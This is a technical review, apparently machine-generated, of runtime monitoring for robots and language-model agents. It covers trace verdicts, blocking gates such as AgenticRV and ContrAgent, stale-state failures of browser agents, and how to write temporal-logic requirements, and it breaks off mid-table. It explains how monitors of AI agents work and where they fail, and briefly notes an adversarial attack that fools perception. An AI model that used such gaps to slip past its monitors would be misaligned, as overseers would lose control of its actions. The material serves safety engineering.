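# Runtime monitoring of autonomous agents in rapidly changing environments

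## What a runtime monitor does and what can change around an agent

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a record of an autonomous agent's behaviour while the agent operates and reports whether that behaviour meets a stated requirement. Engineers attach monitors to robots, vehicles and software agents built on language models, largely because nobody can check in advance everything these systems might do. Researchers call the field runtime verification. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the community that uses this name to a workshop founded in 2001, though research on monitoring began long before under other names.

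Two hypothetical agents, both working in surroundings that keep changing, show what a runtime monitor does. A warehouse robot carries shelves along aisles where people also walk, and its monitor checks that it keeps clear of them, since a mistake can injure someone. A shopping agent, which is a language model controlling a web browser, is told to buy a particular item for at most $100, and its monitor checks the price, since a mistake costs money.

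### Agents, traces and specifications

The *agent* is the part that chooses actions, either the robot's control software or the language model together with the program that turns its choices into clicks. The *environment* is everything else that affects the outcome, such as the people in the aisles, the floor, the shop's website and the seller's pricing. An *event* is one observation of the agent or the environment, and a *trace* is the sequence of events or measurements that the monitor has received so far. For an agent built on a language model, the events are often tool calls, which are the model's requests to outside programs. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence.

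The choice of events determines what a monitor can detect. If the shopping agent's trace includes the item price but not the delivery charge, the monitor can't detect from that trace that the total was $104. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of traces, from a *specification*, which is the text that defines the set. A usable specification is precise enough for a program to evaluate. "Pay at most $100" is too vague because it is unclear whether tax counts.

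*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a *monitor* as something that reads a finite trace and yields a *verdict*. The verdict is usually satisfied, violated or inconclusive, but the definition also allows a probability that the requirement holds.

### What monitoring adds to proof and testing

Model checking, the automatic form of proof from which runtime verification descends, searches every execution of a model of the system for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every execution of the model. But the number of states often grows too large to search, and the result may not hold for the real system, which can differ from the model.

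A monitor can do its basic job without a model of the system because it checks only the trace the running system produces. Mathematically, it decides whether one word belongs to a language, whereas model checking decides whether one language is contained in another. Leucker and Schallhart note that, for nondeterministic finite automata, the membership problem is NLOGSPACE-complete and the containment problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes containment much harder. However, monitoring gives no information about runs that have not happened. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes this as giving up completeness to gain applicability.

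Like monitoring, testing covers a limited number of runs, but an engineer chooses the test inputs. In operation, the inputs depend on customers, colleagues and the weather. Leucker and Schallhart suggest thinking of a monitor left in the finished product as "testing forever".

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose an engineer proves that the warehouse robot always stops in time, provided that nobody in the aisles moves faster than two metres per second. That condition is an *environment assumption*, a statement about the surroundings on which the safety argument relies. If someone sprints for the fire door, the proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time. Leucker and Schallhart recommended checking such assumptions at run time, and learned controllers have made these checks more important. Proof methods typically assume complete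 and accurate models, as Ferrando (2025) points out in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, and they run into fundamental limits when the controller is an opaque neural network or the surroundings are highly dynamic.

### Three verdicts, and when they become final

Suppose the robot is waiting outside a storeroom under the rule "do not enter the room until it is cleared". A monitor that can only answer yes or no to whether the robot has complied would mislead here, because the robot has not broken the rule but still could.

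Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, solve the problem with a third value. LTL is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which the storeroom rule reads ¬*enter* U *cleared* ("not enter, until cleared"). Their definition turns on how the trace could continue. The verdict is violated if no continuation would satisfy the rule, satisfied if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Here are two ways the robot's wait could end:

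| Step | Robot waits for clearance | Verdict | Robot does not wait | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot stops at the door | Inconclusive | Robot stops at the door | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Nothing happens | Inconclusive | Nothing happens | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Clearance arrives | Satisfied (final) | Robot enters | Violated (final) |
| 4 | Robot enters | Satisfied | Clearance arrives | Violated |

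Whichever event comes first settles the verdict, and a clearance at step 4 does not repair an entry at step 3. Leucker and Schallhart state the two principles behind this. Under *impartiality*, a monitor gives no definite verdict while some continuation could still lead to a different one. Under *anticipation*, it gives the definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree. (Strictly, the "until" of temporal logic also requires that a clearance eventually come, which the English rule does not. The table is the same either way, because no finite trace can show that a clearance will never arrive.)

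For some rules, a monitor can never reach one or both of the final verdicts. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use the example of an office robot that must never visit a conference room while it is occupied. A single such visit makes the verdict "violated", but no period of compliance, however long, makes it "satisfied". The rule "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" never receives either verdict, because a pending acknowledgement might still come and a new request might always follow. Elkoussy and Perez postpone checking rules of this kind until the agent's run has ended, which does not help during operation. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) stresses, the trace available then is only the beginning of a run still in progress.

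A final verdict also applies only to the rule as written. If a worker walks into the storeroom just after the clearance, the monitor still returns "satisfied" because the rule required only that a clearance come before the agent's entry. A rule modelled on the conference-room example would catch the problem if the trace records who is in the room.

### Observing and blocking

Runtime verification in the narrow sense only detects violations. An offline monitor analyzes a recording after the run, while an online monitor works during it. Bartocci and colleagues divide online monitoring into synchronous monitoring, where the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it, and asynchronous monitoring, where the system keeps running. Asynchronous monitoring usually slows the system less but can detect violations late.

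Preventing a violation, unlike detecting one, requires holding the action back while the monitor checks it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds this distinction into AgenticRV, a monitoring framework for language-model agents. In AgenticRV, an observation event only reports activity, while a decision event holds an operation until the monitors have returned their verdicts. *MENTOR* (2026) describes another blocking monitor, which sits between a tool-using agent and its environment and checks the order of calls and the values of their arguments. For the shopping agent, a monitor that only observes would report that $110 had left the account, while a blocking monitor could stop the payment request before it reached the shop.

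Ferrando tested AgenticRV on scripted sequences containing 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe under the chosen rules. Without a monitor, all six went through. With two monitors, one checking timing and approvals and the other checking the content and destination of reports, the system blocked all six and no safe requests. Because the violations were written to fit the rules, the test shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work with an agent that chooses its own actions.

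Blocking also complicates the idea of a final verdict. If the rule is that the agent must never request an unapproved payment, such a request violates the rule even when it is blocked, and the monitor's verdict stays "violated" from then on. A policy of blocking whenever the verdict is "violated" would then refuse all later payments, including approved ones. To avoid this, Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. The gate checks whether the current request is permissible given the relevant history, and the log keeps the rejected attempt.

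### Four kinds of change

So far the storeroom and the shop have mostly stayed the same while the monitor ran. Real environments change in at least four ways, and each causes a different problem for a monitor.

**The state can change between observation and action.** The shopping agent reads a price of $95 and decides to buy, but the price is $110 by the time its click lands. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in which agents were told to buy if the price was at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 when the agent acted. All ten open-source browser agents in the study failed on at least one of three kinds of page change. Agents that located buttons through the page's underlying structure, instead of by screen position, often coped when the layout shifted. This did not protect them against changed values, because the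 "buy" button was still the right one and only the price beside it had changed.

An agent can reason from outdated information because its environment may change while it is deciding. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "stale state problem" and contrasts environments that wait for the agent with environments that keep updating while it reasons. In the paper's two video-game environments, a small language model trained only in the waiting version lost at least 97% of its reward under the greatest time pressure. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in an agent that planned at length before moving, whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the games sped up. In one run of the game Snake, the agent steered into a wall because it was following a plan made for a position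 the snake had already left. The high score at the slow setting suggests that the agent's planning was sound but finished too late. Faster models will reduce this problem, but the state can still change during any delay.

**The dynamics or the statistics shift.** Suppose the warehouse gets a new floor coating and the robot now needs 80 centimetres to stop instead of 50. Every sensor reading is fresh and correct, but the monitor's prediction from those readings is wrong. A new reading would fix a stale price, but it doesn't help here because the fault is in the rule that predicts the next moment from the current one. The frequency of events can also change, as when a new night shift starts cutting through aisles that the day shift avoided. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the conditions that produced a system's setup data and the conditions it meets in operation.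 Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot controllers are known to generalise poorly under such shifts. The robot may therefore start behaving worse just as its monitor becomes less accurate.

One response is to monitor the model itself. Methods that can prove an agent adheres to an objective need a model of the agent and environment together, often a Markov decision process, which lists the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) concerns monitors that raise an alarm when the observed behaviour departs significantly from such a model. The paper requires that, if the model is right, the chance of an alarm at any point during the run stay below a chosen limit.

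An update to the agent shows up in the trace in the same way. Ferrando describes language models as "continually updated", and a new version behind the shopping agent might compare more sellers or click sooner, changing the pattern of events even though the shop is the same. Because the monitor's model covers agent and environment jointly, a mismatch does not by itself show which of them changed. An operator who records the agent's version number in the trace can often tell.

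**Participants and connections come and go.** On Monday a contractor's robots start work in the same aisles, and on Tuesday an overhead camera loses its network connection. A rule to keep two metres from every other robot now applies to robots whose positions the monitor may never receive. Without the camera, an empty stretch of trace could mean an empty aisle or a failed connection. Sánchez and colleagues count such problems among the ordinary difficulties of distributed systems, whose components are not all known at deployment. New participants can also change the dynamics of the environment. For example, the contractor's robots may change how people walk.

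**The requirements change.** At noon the shopping agent's user lowers the limit from $100 to $80. A payment of $95 was acceptable at 11:55 but is a violation at 12:05, even though the price, the page and the agent have not changed. A monitor still using the old specification would correctly find that the payment is under $100, but that limit no longer applies, and more data from the shop would not reveal the error. Sánchez and colleagues expect specifications to change during execution in long-running systems, whose components are often recombined for new users.

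### The gap between the verdict and the action

The main difficulty is that a monitor judges an action by conditions it has already observed, but the action takes effect later, when those conditions may have changed. According to Ferrando, blocking can still guarantee safety if four requirements are met. Every effect must pass through a gate where the monitor can hold it. Checks and effects must strictly alternate, so that each check uses the current history. The gate must reject every action that would break the rule, and a rejection or a failure must actually stop the action. Safety then follows by induction, because the history starts out safe and each released action keeps it safe.

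The alternation is the hard part when the environment changes on its own, because the agent can be made to wait but the shop and the people in the aisles cannot. Ferrando therefore adds that if a requirement depends on time or outside observations, the safety model must include them too. Jiang and colleagues trace the browser agents' failures to the same problem, since browsers give an outside program no standard way to freeze a page while it decides.

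Sometimes the system that carries out an action can also do the check. Operating systems do this by checking and using a file in a single operation, and a shop could do the same for the price by accepting orders such as "buy at $100 or less". No comparable method exists for a person stepping out from behind a shelf, so the designer can only shorten the time between check and movement, and leave enough distance to allow for what may happen in the remaining time.

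## The obstacles that surveys of runtime verification report

The broadest list of obstacles to runtime monitoring came from a European research network called Runtime Verification beyond Monitoring, which aimed in part to find uses for monitors outside ordinary software and describe the difficulties there. Sánchez and colleagues reviewed existing methods in seven areas: distributed systems, hybrid systems (physical machines under software control), hardware, security and privacy, transactional systems such as databases, contracts and policies, and very large or unreliable streams of data. They then named the problems they considered most important in each area, for a total of 47 challenges, numbered C1 to C47. These include six for distributed systems, five for hybrid systems, nine for contracts and policies, and eight for large or unreliable data streams.

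These counts show how specialists divided up their subject, not how hard each area is. The group did not try to be complete and called its list a subset of the challenges ahead. A survey of this kind is good evidence of which methods existed at the time and what experts thought was missing. It doesn't measure how often monitors fail in service, so a warehouse operator can't use it to find out whether lost messages or bad camera images cause more missed alarms. Later surveys cover narrower subjects in more depth but have the same limit.

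### Traces with gaps

A monitor's verdict depends on its trace, and a distributed system may not have a single trace. Its components run on different machines, often with separate clocks, so it can be impossible to tell which of two events came first. For example, the storeroom rule requires the robot to wait for clearance before entering. The door controller logs the clearance at 3.1 seconds past the minute, and the robot logs its entry at 3.2 seconds. If the two clocks can disagree by 0.2 seconds, the monitor cannot tell whether the robot obeyed the rule. Some rules never receive a final verdict even on a perfect trace. Challenge C6, the limits of monitorability, is that distribution prevents monitors from checking still more rules.

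Challenge C3, restricted observability, arises because organisations may blur or delete events before sharing them, to keep data confidential. This limits the verdicts a monitor can give. If the contractor in the warehouse doesn't share its robots' positions, a monitor for the two-metre rule can often return only "inconclusive". The warehouse can't always negotiate access in advance, because some components are unknown at deployment.

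Components also fail, but Sánchez and colleagues observed that most research on distributed monitoring assumed that no machine crashed and no message went missing or arrived twice. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, reviewed the work that does not make this assumption. They compared twelve methods for monitoring with incomplete or imprecise traces and collected the reasons traces have gaps. Some gaps are accidental, such as those caused by a dropped wireless connection or by a filter that discards a log message because a programmer gave it the wrong severity level.

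Systems also create gaps deliberately through *load shedding*, dropping some events to keep up with the rest. In one design that Taleb and colleagues describe, a media player may record only a fixed number of events in each interval, and a placeholder replaces any beyond that. The trace then loses the most detail in the busiest periods, which are often the ones that matter for monitoring in a changing environment.

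The harm a gap does depends on the rule. If a rule requires a "stopped" report immediately after every "stop" command, and the network loses the report but delivers the next event, the monitor flags a violation that never happened. If the rule only requires a "stopped" report at some later point, the monitor can skip the gap and still reach the right verdict once a report arrives.

It also matters whether the monitor can detect the gap. Taleb and colleagues distinguish eight cases. In the mildest, the monitor can detect that exactly one event is missing and where. In others, it can detect a gap but not its length, or two events but not their order. In the worst cases, events are missing or corrupted and nothing in the trace shows it. None of the twelve methods deals with events that vanish without a sign, and no method could always do so, because nothing the monitor receives indicates a problem.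 The empty aisle and the failed camera from the previous section are an example. A sequence number on each message would reveal the gap, but not what the missing messages contained.

Even a working sensor on a working connection leaves gaps, because it takes readings only at intervals. This is part of challenge C8. Languages for specifying the behaviour of physical systems typically treat time as continuous and every variable as exactly observable, but a real monitor receives noisy readings at separate moments, and none for some variables. It has to fill in the values between readings, and its verdict can depend on how it does so.

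Suppose the robot must stay at least two metres from people, and two readings half a second apart give 2.2 metres and then 1.8 metres. A monitor that holds each reading until the next one arrives dates the violation to the second reading, while one that draws a straight line between the readings dates it a quarter of a second earlier. Neither would detect a person who leaned in to 1.9 metres and back between two readings of 2.2 metres. The faster people move, the more their distance from the robot can change between readings.

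Noise can even force a change in the requirement. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor receives the altitude only as a probability distribution. The monitor can't check whether the altitude is above 3, but it can check whether the probability of this is at least 0.99. Somebody has to decide that this threshold is high enough.

### Limited time and memory

Challenge C9 is that monitors for physical systems often run on small embedded computers, where bandwidth, memory and processing time are all limited. A monitor can also disturb the system it observes, because the extra instructions that act as probes and record events change the program's timing. Engineers call this the *probe effect*. Sánchez and colleagues point out that removing the probes changes how the program uses the processor's fast memory, so a set of tasks that used to meet its deadlines may start to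 miss them, even though the program should run faster. An engineer who tested the warehouse robot with its probes in place can't assume that the same software will keep to its schedule without them. Probes built into the hardware avoid the disturbance, but they usually record less of what the program is doing internally.

A monitor can save resources by accepting approximate answers. For example, counting exactly how many different devices have sent messages takes memory proportional to the number of devices, while an approximate count takes far less. Sánchez and colleagues would like engineers to be able to specify how much accuracy they will give up to save a given amount of memory or time. When they wrote, such trade-offs existed only for a few fixed kinds of requirement, mostly those involving counts and similar totals.

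Computation time remains an obstacle in the later literature. Taleb and colleagues found that one promising method for events that arrive out of order could not yet handle systems that produce thousands of events per second. The problem is worse when a monitor has to judge a neural network's output. According to Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, methods that provably give accurate estimates of a network's uncertainty take too long for real-time use, while faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. The researchers add that the field is moving quickly and that this could soon change.

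### Learned perception

The warehouse monitor checks the robot's distance from people, but it may depend on a camera and a neural network to locate them. If the network fails to detect someone, that person is missing from the trace, and the monitor reports no violation even if the robot is too close to them. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors are often designed on the assumption that perception output is correct.

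Sánchez and colleagues gave learned components only a short entry, C7. They called the safety of these components a tremendous challenge and suggested searching for inputs that make a network break its specification. Such a search is a form of testing and does not help once the camera captures an unfamiliar scene. During operation, there are also no correct labels to compare the network's answers with. *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) centres on this difficulty and sorts the available methods into three families.

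In one family of methods, a second network is trained on the monitored network's past successes and failures, then used to predict failures during operation. Some of these methods use the robot's record at a particular place, and one allows or prevents autonomous operation depending on how well the robot's pedestrian detector worked there on earlier visits. Methods in another family detect contradictions, such as an object that appears to one of two cameras but not the other, or that vanishes from one video frame to the next. Methods in the remaining family estimate how uncertain the network is or how far an input lies from its training data.

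Changing surroundings can undermine all of these methods. In the table that Rahman and colleagues compiled, 15 of the 35 entries need examples of success and failure from before deployment. A monitor trained on past failures can go out of date along with the network it monitors, because it also depends on its training data. A check for contradictions needs no such examples, but two cameras facing the same glare may both show an occupied aisle as empty. Uncertainty estimates can be unreliable because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when the data differ from those they trained on. Rahman and colleagues also cite research on driving which found that vision systems tend to fail in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather or light, so the monitor may lose usable visual input when the scene is most difficult.

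Ferreira and colleagues separate several ways in which an input can cause trouble, because the remedies differ:

- A dog crosses the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs. The network cannot give a right answer, so the system's response must not depend on getting a better one.
- Fog, darkness or a failing sensor changes the picture but not the objects in it. Noise reduction or a backup sensor may help.
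- A pedestrian detector that learned from summer images meets people in winter coats. The picture is clear and the category is familiar, so neither noise reduction nor a backup sensor solves the problem.
- Someone paints black lines on the road to make the network see a lane. A deliberate attack of this kind is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor as well.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions rather than whether it flags unfamiliar inputs, because some unfamiliar inputs do no harm and networks also make mistakes on familiar ones. Surveys list many detectors, but Ferreira and colleagues write that studies use different evaluation methods and reach conflicting results, and that the research does not yet support firm conclusions about which detectors work. An earlier comparison led by Ferreira found several methods unsatisfactory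 despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Requirements that are hard to write down

Even a monitor with perfect observations needs a specification to check them against. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) asked how a regulator could approve a system that makes its own decisions. They listed dozens of published standards for robots, cars, aircraft and medical equipment, and concluded that it was not yet possible to turn such documents into formal specifications that a program can check. Most of the standards also offered little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty.

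Monitoring is difficult partly because many rules assume a human operator. Researchers had already checked the decision-making software of an unmanned aircraft against a subset of the Rules of the Air, which pilots must know. But pilots are also expected to cope with situations that no rule describes. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers: quick reactions, explicit rules, and principles for unusual situations. One of their example principles is that a car should slow down if the risk of collision seems high or if it has little confidence in its perceptions. A human driver could follow that advice, but a monitor would need numerical thresholds for "high" risk and "little" confidence.

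Ferreira and colleagues show why a safety goal can be hard to translate into a checkable rule. For an industrial robot, "do not collide with a human" can become a comparison between the braking distance and the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The rule ignores what the obstacle is, which may be acceptable in a factory. But a car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian and perhaps only slow down for another vehicle. A laser can't make that distinction, and a car that stopped for everything would hardly be usable. No simple rule about a camera's pixel values can identify a pedestrian either, so the requirement has to refer to the neural network's output, which makes specification depend on perception.

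A written requirement may not stay valid. Sánchez and colleagues expect the overall specification of a long-running distributed system to combine smaller ones from different users, who may use different notations and levels of detail. Their challenge C39 concerns policies that change. On a social network, for example, a user may decide to show a post to fewer people, or a policy may have the change built in, such as "My boss cannot know my location between 20:00-23:59 every day".

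The rule about the boss refers to the time but never changes, so a monitor with a clock and a suitable notation can apply it indefinitely. When the user edits the policy, however, the monitor must receive the new text, and somebody has to decide what happens to actions already under way. For the shopping agent, "at most $100 on weekdays and $50 at weekends" is a fixed rule that refers to the time, while the noon message that lowers the limit to $80 changes the requirement. Sánchez and colleagues knew of early work that added time or automata (simple state machines) to privacy policies, but of no general solution.

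Safety arguments also need a description of the environment, and this description can be harder to obtain than the requirement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where programs reportedly made more than 75% of trades in US public securities markets by 2014. Engineers could in principle prove that a trading program behaves stably, but the proof would need a good model of the market, which consists largely of rival programs whose owners keep them secret. Fisher and colleagues consider verification to be of little value without a precise model, and they warn of unpredictable runaway feedback loops.

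Their account of driverless trains describes an automated underground line in Nürnberg that had run for more than a decade without an accident. Obstacles on underground tracks are rare, so an assumption that the track ahead is clear usually holds. Trams and regional trains meet pedestrians, animals and fallen trees, so the same assumption would need constant checking. Much of the difference in difficulty comes from the surroundings rather than the train.

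### Which obstacles have gained methods

Taleb and colleagues review twelve methods for handling incomplete traces, most of them older than the 2018 list. The methods fill gaps with every possible event, reason about unknown values or estimate probabilities. All but the three statistical methods are sound, meaning that any definite verdict they return is correct. Most are not complete, so they may return no definite verdict even where the trace would justify one, and the rest are complete only for part of their specification language. Taleb and colleagues also complain that researchers have presented their methods in isolation, with little comparison between them.

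Researchers have developed many methods for monitoring learned perception since 2018, though their performance is in doubt, as described above. Researchers have also made some progress on combining monitoring with prevention, which Sánchez and colleagues listed as an open question for smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically). Ferrando's 2026 conditions for a safe gate are one answer for software agents.

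Other obstacles have changed less. Vague requirements appear in the 2018 list, the 2020 certification framework and the 2024 perception survey, which puts the lack of a well-defined specification first among the difficulties of machine learning. Ferrando (2025) and Manganaris and colleagues (2026) again discuss learned components (C7) and idealised models (C8). The problem of losses that leave no sign in the trace remains unsolved, and the surveys still give no general method for policies that change while a system runs.

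This comparison is weakened by the surveys' different scopes. Taleb and colleagues had no reason to discuss changing policies, nor did Rahman and colleagues have any reason to discuss distributed clocks, so an obstacle missing from a later survey may only have been off topic. The older lists also miss problems that arrived with newer agents. Sánchez and colleagues wrote before language models were controlling web browsers. The delays they discuss mostly arise in networks and monitors, but in the 2026 experiments on browser agents, the page changed while the agent itself was still deciding what to do.

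### Which changes make each obstacle worse

The table below matches obstacles from the surveys to the four kinds of change described in the previous section. Only Ferreira and colleagues sort their problems by kind of change, and they do so only for perception. The other pairings are inferences from how each obstacle works, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Obstacle | Changes that worsen it most | Reason |
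|---|---|---|
| Components unknown at deployment | Participants and connections | A newcomer may send events that the monitor cannot interpret |
| C3, restricted observability | Participants and connections | Each new owner may withhold different data |
| C6, limits of monitorability | State; participants and connections | Events closer together, on more machines, are harder to put in order |
| Incomplete traces | State; participants and connections | Connections fail, and busy periods trigger load shedding |
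| C7, learned components | Dynamics or statistics | Inputs stop resembling the training data |
| C8, sampled and noisy data | State | More happens between two readings |
| C9, limited resources | State; participants and connections | There are more events to process and less time for each verdict |
| Poor model of the environment | Dynamics or statistics; participants and connections | The model describes conditions or rivals that no longer exist |
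| Requirements that are hard to formalise | Requirements | Every revision needs a new translation |
| C39, evolving policies | Requirements | The monitor may go on checking a rule that its user has withdrawn |

Better equipment helps with only some of the problems in these rows. A faster sensor narrows the gap between readings, and a faster processor shortens the wait for a verdict. Neither helps if the network's training data included no winter coats, or if the monitor still uses the old price limit. Designers need to know more than that the environment "changes quickly" to decide what to buy or build.

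### Speed as a problem in its own right

The surveys cover change in much more depth than the speed of change. Of the 47 challenges, C42 comes closest to addressing speed. It concerns monitors that split a heavy stream of events among several computers. If events start to arrive faster, or in a different mix, the monitor may have to divide the work again while it runs, without losing information about the events each computer has already received. Sánchez and colleagues consider it difficult both to detect such a shift and to react to it.

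The surveys also explain why fast streams cause trouble for rules about the future. Many monitors report verdicts in the order of the events. If a rule requires every request to be answered within ten seconds, the verdict on a request made at noon may not be available until ten seconds past noon, and the monitor can't report any violation it finds in the meantime until then. A monitor that reports violations as soon as it finds them avoids this delay, but its user then has to work out which event each verdict belongs to.

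However, C42 is about the rate of events, which doesn't measure how fast the environment changes. A thousand thermometers in a quiet warehouse produce a heavy stream of readings in which almost nothing changes. One person running towards the robot adds only a few readings, but these may be out of date before the robot brakes. In that case, the important quantity is how much the situation can change between an observation and the action that depends on it.

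The perception surveys deal mainly with differences between training and operation, whether these appear overnight or over a season. Rahman and colleagues mention periodic and seasonal variation in places that a robot visits repeatedly, which is slow enough for the robot to learn from one visit to the next. Fisher and colleagues give the clearest example of speed as an obstacle, which concerns trading. Their three-layer scheme has a layer for unusual situations that could suspend normal trading during a crash, but they doubt that anyone would use such a layer in practice because trading is too fast.

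## Writing requirements that still apply when conditions change

A warehouse worker can understand the instruction "keep a safe distance from people", but a monitor can't check it until someone decides which distance counts as safe, how to measure it, and whether the rule applies while the robot is parked. Each of these decisions also ties the rule to the conditions its author had in mind, so the way an engineer writes a rule affects how well it still works when the floor, the connection or the user's instructions change.

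### From a sentence to a formula

To write "the robot must stop when someone gets close" in linear temporal logic, the notation used for the storeroom rule, an engineer first has to define *close* and *stopped* as statements that are true or false at each step. The main operators are G *p* (*p* holds at every step from now on), F *p* (*p* holds now or at some later step), X *p* (*p* holds at the next step) and *p* U *q* (*p* holds until *q* does). The sentence becomes G(*close* → F *stopped*), or "whenever someone is close, the robot eventually stops".

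The same operators can express order. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that must pass waypoint A and then waypoint B on the way to its destination, D. The formula is (¬B U A) ∧ (¬D U B) ∧ F D. The first part rules out reaching B before A, the second rules out reaching D before B, and the third requires the aircraft to reach D.

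The stopping formula has two weaknesses. A robot that stops an hour later satisfies it, and the definition of "close" is hidden outside the formula. *Signal temporal logic* deals with both by using comparisons between measurements and by attaching time intervals to the operators. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres and *v* is the robot's speed in metres per second, the rule could be:

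G(*d* < 3 → F[0,2] (*v* ≤ 0.1))

Whenever a person is within three metres, the speed must fall to 0.1 or less within two seconds. This requirement still allows the robot to stop for an instant and drive on. If the author meant that it should stay still for five seconds, the last part of the formula has to be F[0,2] G[0,5] (*v* ≤ 0.1). The English sentence doesn't specify how long the robot must stay still, and people often notice this only when they write the formula.

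### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the robot came to breaking a rule. *Robustness* is a number that does. For "always stay at least 1 m away", it is the minimum over the trace of the distance minus 1:

ρ = min (*d*(*t*) − 1)

| Second | Distance (m) | Distance − 1 | Minimum so far | Minimum of last two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
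| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The robustness of this trace is −0.1 because the robot came 10 cm too close. The true value could be lower if the closest approach fell between two readings. A positive value partway through is provisional, since a later reading can lower the minimum but never raise it. The last column shows the values for a different rule, "the robot kept its distance during the last two readings". That rule looks only at the past, so its value at each second is final, and it recovers once the robot has moved away.

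Other rules follow the same pattern. "At some time" takes the maximum instead of the minimum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. If a rule combines a distance with a speed, the engineer has to choose scales for them, because otherwise the formula compares metres with metres per second.

### Keeping assumptions apart from the requirement

Suppose the engineer set the 1 m limit by adding 0.5 m for people's movements and measurement error to the robot's stopping distance of 0.5 m. If the warehouse's new floor coating raises the stopping distance to 0.8 m, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.3 m. At second 2 in the table, the robot is 1.2 m from a person, so the robustness is +0.2 under the old limit and −0.1 under the new one. A monitor that still used the old limit would report that the requirement was met at a distance that is no longer safe.

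Writing the rule as *d* ≥ *s* + 0.5, where *s* is the current stopping distance, avoids this as long as something keeps *s* up to date. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with military planning agents in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, where safe distances and time windows are configurable. They say they have not validated the values, so their tests show whether the rules work with given numbers, but not whether the numbers are right.

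The original calculation relied on two environment assumptions, that the robot can stop within 0.5 m and that nobody moves faster than two metres per second. Putting everything into one formula, "if the assumptions hold, the robot stays at least 1 m away", can hide a violation, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. When someone sprints down the aisle and the robot gets too close, the formula is still satisfied.

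Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each requirement as a contract with two formulas: an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Their monitor, ContrAgent, checks the two formulas separately. It blocks the action if either formula fails, and its report identifies which one, so an operator knows whether to investigate the agent or its surroundings. Some assumptions, such as how often people usually cross an aisle, need a statistical test rather than a formula.

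### Rules that no finite trace can settle

In Schirmer's account of *monitorability*, a trace is a *good prefix* if it settles the verdict as "satisfied", a *bad prefix* if it settles the verdict as "violated", and an *ugly prefix* if no continuation, however long, can settle it. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. "Always stay 1 m away" is monitorable because a reading that violates it can always still arrive. The rule "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" is not monitorable because every trace is an ugly prefix, so the rule never receives a final verdict.

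Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect violations. Under G(*request* → F[0,10] *acknowledgement*), a request that goes unacknowledged for ten seconds produces a bad prefix. The monitor still can't return "satisfied" while further requests are possible. The deadline is also another number that may be wrong in new conditions, since a limit chosen for a quiet network may raise needless alarms on a busy one.

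The unit of the deadline matters too. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets people writing requirements set a deadline as a number of events, which leaves less time to respond when events are frequent. Kekatos and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which one tool call makes several facts true at once but the monitor gives each fact its own step. This lengthens every time window without producing an error message.

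There are two ways to avoid choosing a deadline. One is to wait for the end of the run, as ContrAgent does. It then reminds the agent of unfinished obligations and records a failure if they remain unfinished. This suits a shopping session but not a robot that runs for months. The other is to write rules that refer only to the past or present, such as "launch only if clearance arrived within the permitted window". Kekatos and colleagues write every rule this way, so no later event can overturn a verdict. They acknowledge that they therefore can't express the requirement that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility.

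### Rules that change during operation

Some requirements change more often than others. Schirmer sorts the properties that an aircraft monitor might check into five levels, from single components up to the conditions under which any mission may take place. The table pairs Schirmer's examples with illustrative changes that could force a revision.

| Level | Example from Schirmer | Possible reason to revise it |
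|---|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner gives a valid measurement every second | A new sensor |
| System | Laser and camera data arrive within 100 milliseconds of each other | A new perception program |
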